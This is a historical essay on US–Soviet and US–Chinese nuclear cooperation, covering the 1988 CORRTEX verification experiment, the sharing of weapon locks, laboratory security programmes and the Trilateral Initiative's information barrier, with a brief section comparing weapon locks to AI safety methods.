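The 26% uncertainty corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in either direction, as the State Department had predicted in 1986 for the Soviet test site. But Pound and Kent assumed a perfectly spherical shock wave and used only tests that had produced usable data. Some of the official yields also relied partly on hydrodynamic measurements, so the comparison was not completely independent. An inspector in a foreign country would probably get somewhat less accurate results.

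### What inspectors needed to see

Unlike distant seismometers, CORRTEX can't record an explosion without the host's help, because its cable must be close to the bomb and the visitors must know what lies between the two. They need rock samples, the depth and shape of the holes for the bomb and the cable, and a look at the bomb's canister. A long canister can distort the shock wave, and van der Vink and Paine report that placing the bomb at one end can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Drilling the holes and installing the equipment took eight to ten weeks, so inspectors would have to live at the test site for about that long before each explosion.

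All this gave the visitors a chance to learn things unrelated to the yield. They could watch how the host prepared a test. The outside of the canister might reveal features of the design, especially for weapons meant to direct their energy in a beam. The greatest risk of revealing secrets came from the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that the measuring cables also pick up. CORRTEX uses the pulse's arrival to time the explosion, but a detailed recording of the pulse would show how the bomb was built and how well it worked.

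The main protection was restricting what the equipment could record. American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorder to time the pulse without capturing its details, and Lamb notes that the United States could insist on the same restriction for Soviet equipment in Nevada. The hosts could also require the visitors to keep their recorders in metal enclosures that block radio signals. Cables in a separate hole were less intrusive than cables next to the bomb, although the 1988 experiment used both.

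The treaty protocol that followed in 1990, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), set these limits out in detail. Inspectors could measure and examine the outside of the canister and watch workers lower it into the ground, but they had no right to look inside. If the test was in a tunnel, the host could take up to 24 hours to load the explosives after the inspectors had measured the canister. The host drilled the satellite hole, about 11 metres from the bomb's hole, and the inspectors could normally install no more than six sensing cables in it. The inspectors had to explain their recording format and supply the computer program so that the host could read any digital data they collected. The host kept sole control of the test and did not have to wait if the inspectors'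 equipment broke down.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these rules raised the ceiling on inspection, because inspectors could now come within metres of a bomb without learning how it worked. But the rules also limited canisters to 12 metres in a standard test, and American laboratories had to check whether such restrictions would interfere with their own programme. The laboratories concluded that they could manage for the next several years.

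### The two explosions

The American test, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The Soviet team had cables in both holes and could use Soviet seismic stations. Lamb reports that it also had recordings from the stations that NRDC and the Soviet Academy had installed in the United States, so the private project supplied data to the official one.

According to press reports, the Americans expected a yield of about 140 kilotons and seismic stations confirmed it, but CORRTEX gave roughly 155 to 163. The Soviet news agency TASS said the Americans' preferred method showed that the United States had broken the treaty. The State Department replied that the test had conformed to the limit, and C. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said the yield was clearly below it.

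The reading did not discredit CORRTEX. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the higher figure was 16% too large, which van der Vink and Paine acknowledge was within the 30% error that officials had claimed for the method abroad. But the State Department had claimed an error of 15% for Nevada, where American scientists knew the rock best. Lamb calculated that, with errors that small, two readings as high as these would occur together only about once in 300 tries. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to analyse the radioactive debris to get a better figure. American officials now had to explain, as Soviet officials had for years, why a measurement above 150 kilotons did not prove a violation.

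The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans put CORRTEX cables in both holes but chose not to record the explosion with nearby seismometers. Lamb attributes this choice to the administration's strong support for CORRTEX. The White House announced the same day, in a statement now in the Reagan Library (1988), that the experiments had demonstrated "the effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX". The announcement can hardly have been based on a full analysis of the data so soon after the explosion.

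According to the figures reported from Nevada, the seismic estimate was closer to the expected yield than the on-site CORRTEX measurement was, but one explosion is too few to show which method is more accurate.

The American government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion or of the five earlier Soviet tests. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said in July 1989 that his side had proposed publication and the Americans had declined. A former American ambassador to the talks said only that the two sides had never agreed to publish. NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up. Independent seismologists therefore lacked some of the best data for improving their yield estimates.

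### Whether on-site measurement was indispensable

The administration's argument for CORRTEX depended on how much more accurate it was than seismology. Lamb offers a way to judge what the extra accuracy was worth. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, he calculates, a test of 164 kilotons has a one-in-four chance of appearing to be within the limit. For any uncertainty factor F at 95% confidence, the size of a test with that chance of passing is

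Y = 150 × F^0.344

The table applies this to the methods available in 1988.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Test with a one-in-four chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers, official American figure | 2 | 190 kilotons |
| Distant seismometers, best methods without calibration | 1.6 | 176 kilotons |
| Distant seismometers, calibrated for the Soviet site | 1.3 | 164 kilotons |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site | 1.3 | 164 kilotons |

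Replacing the best uncalibrated seismic methods with CORRTEX would have made a difference of about 12 kilotons. The administration never explained why it needed this much precision, and Lamb wonders whether it had simply adopted the best figure CORRTEX seemed able to reach. Calibration would achieve the same improvement without sending inspectors to every large test. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar conclusion in May 1988, before either explosion. Administration witnesses told Congress that the office's report was flawed, but gave no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

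The important advantage of on-site measurement was that it gave the United States a yield figure that did not depend on Soviet honesty. Seismologists can calibrate a test site only if they trust the yields they receive, and a government that wanted to cheat could supply false ones. This is a good argument for measuring one or a few explosions on site, as the experiment did, but a much weaker one for measuring every large test. Lamb thought that limited use for calibration would bring many of the benefits without most of the drawbacks.

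CORRTEX was also of little use for verifying anything stricter than the existing treaty. Under a 10-kiloton limit, the satellite hole would have to be within about four metres of the bomb, which was at or beyond what drillers could do at such depths. CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because it required the host to announce the explosion months ahead and help prepare the site. Verifying a complete ban would still need seismometers.

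### The 1990 protocol and ratification

For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the protocol let the verifying side use hydrodynamic measurement, record the explosion at designated seismic stations in the host country, or do both. For tests above 35 kilotons, the verifying side could send inspectors to examine the site and take rock samples. The host had to give at least 200 days' notice of such tests, and the verifying side had 20 days to decide what to measure.

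If a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could still make hydrodynamic measurements at two of its largest tests, even if they were below that threshold. After five years, the guaranteed minimum fell to one test a year. These guarantees were meant to build confidence and help each side improve its own monitoring.

The Senate unanimously consented to both treaties on 25 September 1990. Its leaders had agreed beforehand not to allow amendments. The resolution supported both continued testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The George H. W. Bush administration said it would consider further restrictions only after the new arrangements had been in operation for a time, but did not specify how long. This was a retreat from the 1987 agreement, in which the two sides had promised to start negotiating further limits once they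 had ratified the treaties.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, but the new inspection rights covered only tests at least 200 days later, from the end of June 1991. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, so the United States, which had insisted on CORRTEX for seven years, never had a Soviet explosion to measure under the treaty. The United States continued testing until 1992, so only Soviet and then Russian inspectors had tests to visit.

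### Did the experiment delay a test ban?

Van der Vink and Paine think the officials who had promoted CORRTEX lost little from this outcome. They see the years of negotiation over a method that could not verify a complete ban as another way to delay one. Their strongest evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, a senior Pentagon official under Reagan. Soon after leaving office in 1988, he wrote that some in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on monitoring techniques irrelevant to a full ban would make it easier to resist demands for one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

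The administration's conduct fits this account. In June 1988, it told Congress that comparing CORRTEX with seismic stations on Soviet soil "would serve no practical purpose", while complaining that there was too little data to prove seismologists right. It then left its own seismometers out of the Semipalatinsk experiment. It was also open about its opposition to a test ban. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House repeated Barker's argument for continued testing in a statement that is also in the Reagan Library (1988).

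That openness also makes it harder to show that the experiment delayed anything. Reagan had refused to join the Soviet moratorium in 1985, well before the two sides agreed on the experiment, and he would hardly have signed a ban in 1988 even without the experiment. The negotiations may have weakened the pressure from Congress, where the House had voted for severe limits in 1986, but van der Vink and Paine do not show by how much. They also credit the talks with establishing that inspectors could visit nuclear test sites, a precedent that would help to verify a ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the treaty as laying groundwork for the later Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. There is therefore strong evidence of what motivated at least some officials, but little evidence of what effects the experiment had.

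The Soviet Union had its own reasons to agree. A foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Soviet negotiators did not want to offend the Americans after the moratorium failed to win them over, because they hoped for agreements on strategic weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapons designers, who responded warmly to the American proposal, saw CORRTEX as a way to deflect domestic pressure for a test ban. If so, the two countries' weapons establishments shared an interest in the experiment that had little to do with verification.

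### Did it build trust?

The scientists who took part remember it differently. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, not the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who said he had imagined Soviet people quite differently and could no longer see how the two countries could start a war. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, called the experiment a breakthrough that nobody would have believed possible a year earlier. Robinson has also described the contact as a source of trust.

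These are mostly recollections from people who were proud of what they had done, and many of them went on to work together. But participants told Lamb something similar in 1988. They said each side could ask the other questions, get answers and resolve concerns. Later events also support the recollections. The weapons laboratories kept in touch after 1988 and began joint research in the following decade, which scientists on both sides trace back to the experiment.

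Trust among scientists had less effect on their governments. The United States did not soften its charge of "likely" violations until 1990, when it also had newly published Soviet yields to consider. The protocol specifies the width of the holes, the density of the material that fills them and the volume of the rock samples. Negotiators included most of this detail so that neither government had to take the other's word. Personal contact probably made the rules easier to work out, since each team had seen how the other ran a test.

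In 2013, the US Department of Energy and the Russian nuclear agency Rosatom sent delegations to the Nevada site to mark the experiment's 25th anniversary. Five years later, neither government marked the 30th. The veterans at Snezhinsk instead wrote to Hecker, asking him to pass on their congratulations to the Americans who had taken part. He replied that he hoped the two countries would work together again.

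## Sharing the design of nuclear weapon locks

In the early 1960s, the United States let the Soviet Union know about the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. This took very little effort, whereas measuring each other's bombs in 1988 required a 105-page agreement and months of work at both test sites. Securing Soviet weapons also protected Americans. The United States had much the same reason to help China and Pakistan, but it refused to share its locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001.

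### What the locks prevent

A permissive action link is essentially a switch in the weapon's firing circuit. Sanger and Broad (2007), in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a New York Times report, explain that entering the right number starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most links stop working after a fixed number of wrong entries, which prevents a thief from trying every code. If the code has six digits and the link allows five tries, a thief guessing at random has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting in. Some disabled links also set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. A delicate part of the design is burying the link so deep in the weapon that nobody can bypass it.

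The lock is designed to keep anyone without the code from detonating the warhead, so it cannot stop a leader who has the code. Other features keep the warhead from exploding in a fire or a plane crash.

The United States wanted locks because it had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO allies in Europe, including some for allied forces to use. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were worried enough to stop sending more weapons until plans for the locks were under way. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one.

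Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options on 29 May 1962, in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order Kennedy issued eight days later. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
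- preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle
- making a captured weapon useless

Existing measures gave some protection against disturbed individuals. To make a captured weapon useless, engineers would have to develop a mechanism that destroyed it if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

The equipment available in 1962 was much cruder. For most aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, the Atomic Energy Commission recommended an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with one, so technicians would instead put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Wiesner had no specific proposal for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile that was awkwardly small and might be deployed close to the front.

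Wiesner priced five versions of the programme. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered all the weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. He also ordered urgent research on better locks.

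American commanders had resisted the locks, fearing that one might fail when they needed the weapon. Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. If necessary, headquarters could also give the unlocking number to the American officer guarding a weapon, who could then use it as quickly as before.

### What Moscow learned

There is less evidence that the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks. Kennedy's order and Wiesner's memo concern NATO and don't mention telling Moscow. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, so Moscow could learn about them without any negotiation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the episode as cooperation and concludes from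 it that earlier contact between experts can be critical. This suggests scientists also discussed the locks in private, but the paper was published six decades later, and it is unclear who in Washington approved any private disclosure.

How much the United States shared is also uncertain. Officials told Sanger and Broad that it had in the past shared ideas about its safeguards but not the technologies. They were speaking generally, but this is plausible for the Soviet case in the 1960s. Soviet engineers could design their own coded switch once they knew that one could block the firing circuit, and American drawings might have shown them how American warheads worked.

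Early Soviet weapons had no such switch. The General Staff gave units codes in advance, and the units checked any order to deploy the weapons against those codes (Podvig, 2025, *False alarms and incidents*). Devices that physically blocked the use of a weapon came much later.

The Cuban missile crisis gave Moscow its own reasons to want locks on nuclear weapons. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, reports that the Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards. Fidel Castro urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded. On 26 October, the Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliev, asked for authority to prepare tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refused, and its procedures for controlling the weapons worked. Kramer argues that the crisis taught Soviet leaders to add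 technical devices to those procedures, especially for weapons abroad, though he cautions that the most important documents were still in Moscow.

This explanation is an alternative to the American disclosure, and the two are hard to separate because McNaughton spoke within weeks of the crisis. Moscow also had a simpler way to keep control. When it arranged in the 1960s to store nuclear warheads in several Eastern European countries, it had Soviet troops guard them. A senior officer from the region later said that nobody from his side could enter the stores.

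The Los Angeles Times (1991) cited two specialists, Pavlov and Blair, who said that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership. Blair also said that during the attempted coup that August, three senior commanders had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it unsettling that the main obstacle to a launch had been the opposition of individual officers. Because the leadership controlled the codes, the locks offered little protection against plotters who might take over the leadership.

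The Soviet Union adopted nuclear weapon locks within three decades of Kennedy's order. It might well have done so without American help.

### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (European Journal of International Relations, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why states share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals in some cases but not others. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he argues that sharing depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A state can share a simple safeguard by describing it, but a complex one requires practical knowledge that engineers gain by building and testing things and can't fully write down. To pass that knowledge on, engineers from both countries have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing secrets about its own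 weapons.

Ding examines American cooperation with the Soviet Union (later Russia) and with China, including cases where it failed. The early Soviet case fits Ding's argument well. Wiesner had called the equipment simple in 1962, and the idea behind it can be explained in one sentence, so the United States could share that idea with a country it had almost gone to war with.

Cooperation with Russia after the Cold War went further. American and Russian specialists worked to secure Russian nuclear material, and federal scientists told Sanger and Broad that both governments declassified warhead information to speed up the exchange of safety and security technology. The weapons laboratories had already been in contact since the 1988 experiment. As one would expect from Ding's argument, difficult technology moved between people who had learned to work together.

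The Clinton administration decided that sharing the locks with China was too risky. Its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how the American systems worked. A description of the basic idea could hardly have done either, since it had been public for 30 years. China presumably lacked the know-how for building a modern lock into a warhead. The refusal therefore supports Ding, but the Soviet and Chinese cases differ in what was at stake as well as in trust, because Washington never had to decide whether to give the Soviet Union of 1962 the kind of help it denied China.

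After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing the locks with Pakistan. Many government nuclear experts were in favour because they thought Pakistan's weapons were especially vulnerable to terrorists, but some officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable their arsenal. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, took the Times report as definitive evidence that Pakistan never got the locks.

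Instead, the United States spent almost $100 million over six years on training and on equipment such as fences, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. None of this had to go inside a warhead, but Pakistan still often refused to show American officials where or how it used the equipment, to avoid revealing where its weapons were. A former official said that everything took longer than it should have and that nobody could be sure what the programme had achieved. Simple technology was easier to hand over, but the Americans could not check whether it was working because Pakistan did not trust them enough.

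Another explanation for the refusal is legal. Government lawyers concluded that supplying even protective equipment for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme would violate American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states, including China but not Pakistan. The treaty therefore explains the refusal to share with China less well.

Governments have also found ways around legal limits to help partners they trusted. From the early 1970s, American scientists helped France improve its warheads through "negative guidance", also called "20 questions". French scientists described their approach, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. Each American answer disclosed little, but twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). The method works only if the partner already knows enough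 to propose good designs and is willing to reveal its own plans. France could accept that as an ally, but a rival probably would not.

These cases all fit Ding's argument, but they are few, and trust is hard to measure separately from the cooperation it is meant to explain. Countries that trust each other also tend to have better political relations and fewer legal barriers. The argument is most convincing about the limits on what a state can safely share when relations are bad.

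### Would better locks make the weapons more dangerous?

Help with weapon safety can backfire if it makes weapons easier to deploy. Kennedy, for example, had stopped sending weapons to Europe because he doubted their security, and the planned locks removed that reason for holding back. If a lock cuts each weapon's risk of unauthorised use to a quarter, but the country then deploys more than four times as many weapons, the total risk is higher than before. Leaders who trust their locks may also keep more weapons ready to fire, which increases the danger of launching them on a false warning. Locks don't prevent such a launch, because the order to fire would be genuine.

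The objection is strongest when a government is still deciding whether to deploy nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had already sent nuclear weapons to Cuba without locks, so the lack of locks had not stopped it from deploying them. When weapons are already in the field, help with locks reduces an existing danger, unless it leads the government to deploy more.

Sharing locks may also look like approval of the arsenal. After Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998, the Clinton administration hoped to persuade it to give up its weapons, and providing locks would have suggested that the United States accepted them. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought that such reluctance made the world more dangerous. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the Times, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. His argument is stronger when disarmament is unrealistic,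 and the Bush administration had given up hope of it in Pakistan.

Publishing the information would avoid some of these problems. Lewis recalls a 1999 newspaper article in which a friend argued, after Pakistan's military coup, that the United States should declassify basic information about the locks. Publication would not single out any government for help, and a country that built its own locks would not have to worry about a foreign kill switch. But terrorists could read the information too, and some details useful for building a lock could also help a thief defeat it.

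### From locks to AI safety methods

RAND applies the precedent to AI. The United States may again have its own reasons to make a competitor safer, but doing so could help China build more capable AI. RAND therefore considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation and focus on areas such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. Ding's distinction would allow somewhat more cooperation, since a simple technical method might also be safe to describe.

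*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop report, is more optimistic. It treats safety and performance as separate areas of research, so that developers can coordinate on safety while keeping their performance work private. AI companies already publish some of their evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and some of their research on tracing where content came from.

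Ding's work also bears on proposals for "permissive action links for AI", a name that suggests controls to keep an AI system from running or acting without authorisation. It is easy to describe a basic version, in which a program requires a code before it starts the model. But anyone who steals the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run them with a different program that requires no code. Engineers would have to make the control inseparable from the model, much as weapon designers bury a lock inside a warhead, and how to do that would be far harder to share on paper.

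One safety measure in the workshop report, training a model to refuse requests for help with building a bomb, is a good test of Ding's distinction. The basic method takes only a page to describe. Developers collect dangerous requests, pair them with suitable refusals and train the model to give them. A rival could do this with its own model and staff, without either side having to show the other its weights. In these respects, the method resembles the lock of 1962.

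It is harder to train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The model has to recognise a disguised dangerous request and still answer a chemistry student's ordinary question. Developers learn which requests it should refuse by training many versions and watching people try to get around their safeguards. They could write down much of what they learn and send code and data as files, which the recipient can copy exactly. AI engineers might therefore need to work side by side less than weapon designers did.

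But the files may be sensitive. Good test questions about nuclear or biological weapons reveal what specialists consider dangerous, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing such evaluations could leak national security information to the partner. Safety and performance are harder to separate than the workshop report suggests, because methods for teaching a model when to refuse can also make it better at following instructions.

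Two rivals could still exchange the general method, the kinds of failure they had found and a way of scoring the results, while each wrote its own dangerous questions. But neither would know whether the other's questions were good. To find out, their specialists would have to examine the questions together, which would again require the kind of trust that Washington and Beijing lacked in the 1990s.

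## Nuclear laboratories: the American programmes with Russia and China

In the 1990s, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, worked with their counterparts in Russia and China. Much of the work in both countries was on guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in nuclear weapons, and keeping track of how much there was. The Russian programme lasted more than 20 years and cost the United States well over a billion dollars. The Chinese programme was tiny and stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

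### How the Russian laboratories opened

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1990, Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team in Nevada, invited American scientists to Sarov, the secret city where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. The Americans came home with Soviet proposals for joint research. Siegfried Hecker (2017), the director of Los Alamos at the time, recalls getting little response in Washington until the second half of 1991. By then the Soviet Union was collapsing, and President George H. W. Bush had begun to worry that its weapons scientists would take their knowledge to other countries. According to Physics Today, Hecker won over the energy secretary, James Watkins, in early December, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

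The Russian laboratory directors visited Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992, and two weeks later Hecker and five colleagues flew to Sarov. Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb programme, met them at the airfield and said, "I've been waiting forty years for this," according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996).

In Snezhinsk, the other weapons city, the two sides spent a day listing problems to work on together, including keeping weapons secure during dismantlement, preventing their unauthorised use and stopping the spread of weapons knowledge. Hecker heard that National Security Council staff in Washington declared the document did not exist and threw it in the waste-paper basket. Watkins allowed the laboratories to collaborate only on basic science, so they began with joint physics experiments and conferences on computer modelling. Over the years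 they took up almost everything else on the list.

The United States paid for physics research partly to give weapons scientists other work at home, so that they would not emigrate to countries that wanted the bomb. *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories* explains that this was the aim of guidelines the Energy and State Departments issued in March 1992. In his *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a two-volume history by the participants, Hecker argues that unclassified physics also let the scientists learn to trust one another before they turned to the more sensitive work of guarding plutonium.

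### Guarding the material

The Soviet Union had produced about 1,200 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1996 audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that many successor states lacked modern equipment to detect theft, and that authorities in Russia and Europe had already seized stolen material. The audit also found that American help had started slowly. By 1995 the Pentagon had set aside $59 million for better security but had spent only about $4 million of it.

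The programme combined physical protection with accounting. Alarms and sensors detect a thief, and stronger barriers delay one. Accounting means measuring and recording what each store holds, so that staff notice if something is missing, even if the thief works there.

By February 2000, the Energy Department had installed security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them in Russia and the other former Soviet states. Most of these 113 buildings held small quantities, and together they contained only about 7% of the 650 tonnes of nuclear material, according to a GAO audit that year, again called *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The following year, under the same title, GAO reported work to protect 192 tonnes in Russia, but Russian officials feared revealing national secrets, which was delaying systems for several hundred tonnes more. By 2003, new systems were helping to protect 32% of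 Russia's material, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on security at sites with nuclear material, mostly in Russia. Including warhead sites and Pentagon spending, the total was over $2.2 billion. The department described 175 buildings as "secured", but GAO objected that it counted a building once it had received limited upgrades, even if it still needed more extensive ones.

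Hecker writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. Nobody stole a nuclear weapon, there were no serious accidents, and little material or knowledge leaked. It is hard to know how much the programme contributed to this. In 2000, eight years after the first visits, more than nine-tenths of the material was still in buildings without the finished American systems, and no catastrophe had happened there either. Luck may have helped, and so may the dedication of the Russian staff, which had impressed Hecker in 1992.

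### The break with Russia

The programme was in trouble well before the crisis over Ukraine. GAO had questioned whether Russia's leaders were still committed to it, and expected the Energy Department to miss a legal deadline of January 2013 for Russia to take over maintenance of the new systems. The Hudson Institute notes that in 2012 Russia decided to end the original Nunn-Lugar programme, the Pentagon's effort to help dismantle Soviet weapons.

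The Americans cared most about security at Russian sites, while the Russian laboratories were most interested in joint science. Irvin Lindemuth has examined whether American rebuffs of Russian scientific proposals strained the relationship. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet. Washington stopped work on science and nuclear energy but was willing to continue the security work. Moscow wanted the science but no longer wanted help with security at its own sites. Hecker argues that both governments needed the science and the security work, and complains that each treated what the other wanted as a favour.

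At a meeting in Moscow that December, Russian officials told the Americans that Russia was ending their access to the sites of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that this left security upgrades unfinished at eight sites. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert, told PRI (2015) that with relations so bad, it was no longer politically sustainable in Russia to say that the country was weak and needed American help. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, Russia was also giving up less than it would have ten years earlier, because the partners had installed almost all the major equipment they had planned.

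In October 2016, Russia suspended a nuclear research agreement it had signed with the United States three years earlier (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*, 2016). GAO found in 2020 that Russia had set conditions for renewed cooperation that the United States was unwilling to meet.

### The information barrier

Secrecy had kept American specialists away from much of the Russian material. The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) was an attempt to let outsiders check such material without learning its secrets. Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, launched it with the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). The two countries would put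 plutonium and uranium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA inspection to show that they would not use the material in weapons again.

IAEA inspectors normally measure nuclear material in detail. Doing this with a weapon component would reveal how it was made. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear powers to help other states build weapons, and the IAEA had to avoid becoming a channel for such help. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA office for the Initiative, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts first looked for an instrument that could take unrestricted measurements without picking up any secrets. They found none, so they decided to let the detectors measure whatever was needed and to put an information barrier between the detectors and the inspectors.

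The host places a sealed container in the instrument, which then checks three things:

- **Is there plutonium inside?** Each form, or isotope, of plutonium gives off gamma rays of particular energies, which a detector can recognise.
- **Is it weapons-grade?** The same gamma rays show the proportions of the isotopes. The experts required at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
- **Is there enough of it?** Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. By counting the neutrons that arrive together, the instrument works out the mass of plutonium-240, then divides it by that isotope's share to get the total.

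For example, if the instrument measured 0.12 kilograms of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays showed that this isotope made up 6% of the plutonium, the container would hold 0.12 / 0.06 = 2 kilograms of plutonium. A computer behind the barrier would compare this mass with a minimum the parties had agreed for the site. If the minimum were 1.5 kilograms, the inspectors would see only that the container had passed.

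The minimum has to stay fixed. Otherwise, inspectors could keep changing it and measuring again until they had found the secret mass, as in the "20 questions" that French scientists put to the Americans. If they knew that the mass was between 0 and 4 kilograms, they could determine it to within about 4 grams with ten measurements.

Inspectors could measure a random sample of containers instead of every one. The working group assumed that removing about 1% of the stock could matter strategically, and based its sample sizes on that figure. If 1% of the containers in a large store were fakes, inspectors would need to measure about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one fake.

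### Trusting the equipment

The host may suspect that a foreign instrument contains a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors may suspect that the host's instrument will show a pass whatever is in the container. The host can protect itself by building the instrument or examining every part of it, and by never letting it leave the site after it has measured a secret object. But the inspectors then cannot take it apart to check whether it was rigged.

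They can test the instrument beforehand on unclassified plutonium samples. Because they know what the samples contain, they can check that it passes and fails the right ones. But the samples may be quite unlike the real objects, and a rigged instrument might give correct results only when it detects a test.

Random selection makes cheating harder. Suppose the host supplies ten identical copies, and the inspectors choose one for the measurements and four others to take apart. The host's best strategy would be to rig two of the ten, which would give it a one-in-nine chance of getting a rigged copy into use undetected. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise an alteration if they saw one, which is much easier with simple electronics than with an ordinary computer.

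### Why nobody used it

By late 2001, negotiators had nearly finished a model agreement for the inspections and had largely settled how to begin them at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. The working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. But scientists did not demonstrate a prototype of the measuring system until 2009, so the system was probably further from routine use than the report suggested.

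Shea blames politics for the end of the Initiative. A separate agreement in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium had already drawn attention away from it. The new George W. Bush administration did not support the international disarmament agenda that included the Initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen on it than its predecessor had been. Shea writes in the summary of a later conference talk that the two governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

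This outcome fits awkwardly with Coe and Vaynman's theory that a deal is always possible if both sides gain from it and inspections reveal only whether a state is complying. The information barrier came close to meeting the second condition, but the gains were modest. Each country would choose what to submit for inspection, so neither could force the other to give up material it wanted to keep. A pass would show that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from a warhead. The parties had considered checking the warheads themselves but decided that this raised far greater security problems. According to Shea and Rockwood in *Nuclear Disarmament*, the model agreement could still serve as a basis for future inspections.

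### The exchanges with China

American and Chinese weapons scientists were in contact in the 1980s, when both countries were worried about the Soviet Union. Those contacts ended after the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989. The State Department asked for new contacts in 1994 because it wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests and suspected Chinese organisations of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, agreed in 1995.

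Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's projects with China, stresses in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* how different the Chinese programme was from the Russian one. Prindle explains that each side made its own contribution and no American money went to China. There was no emergency to deal with, so the aim was to lay foundations for later cooperation. The programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories.

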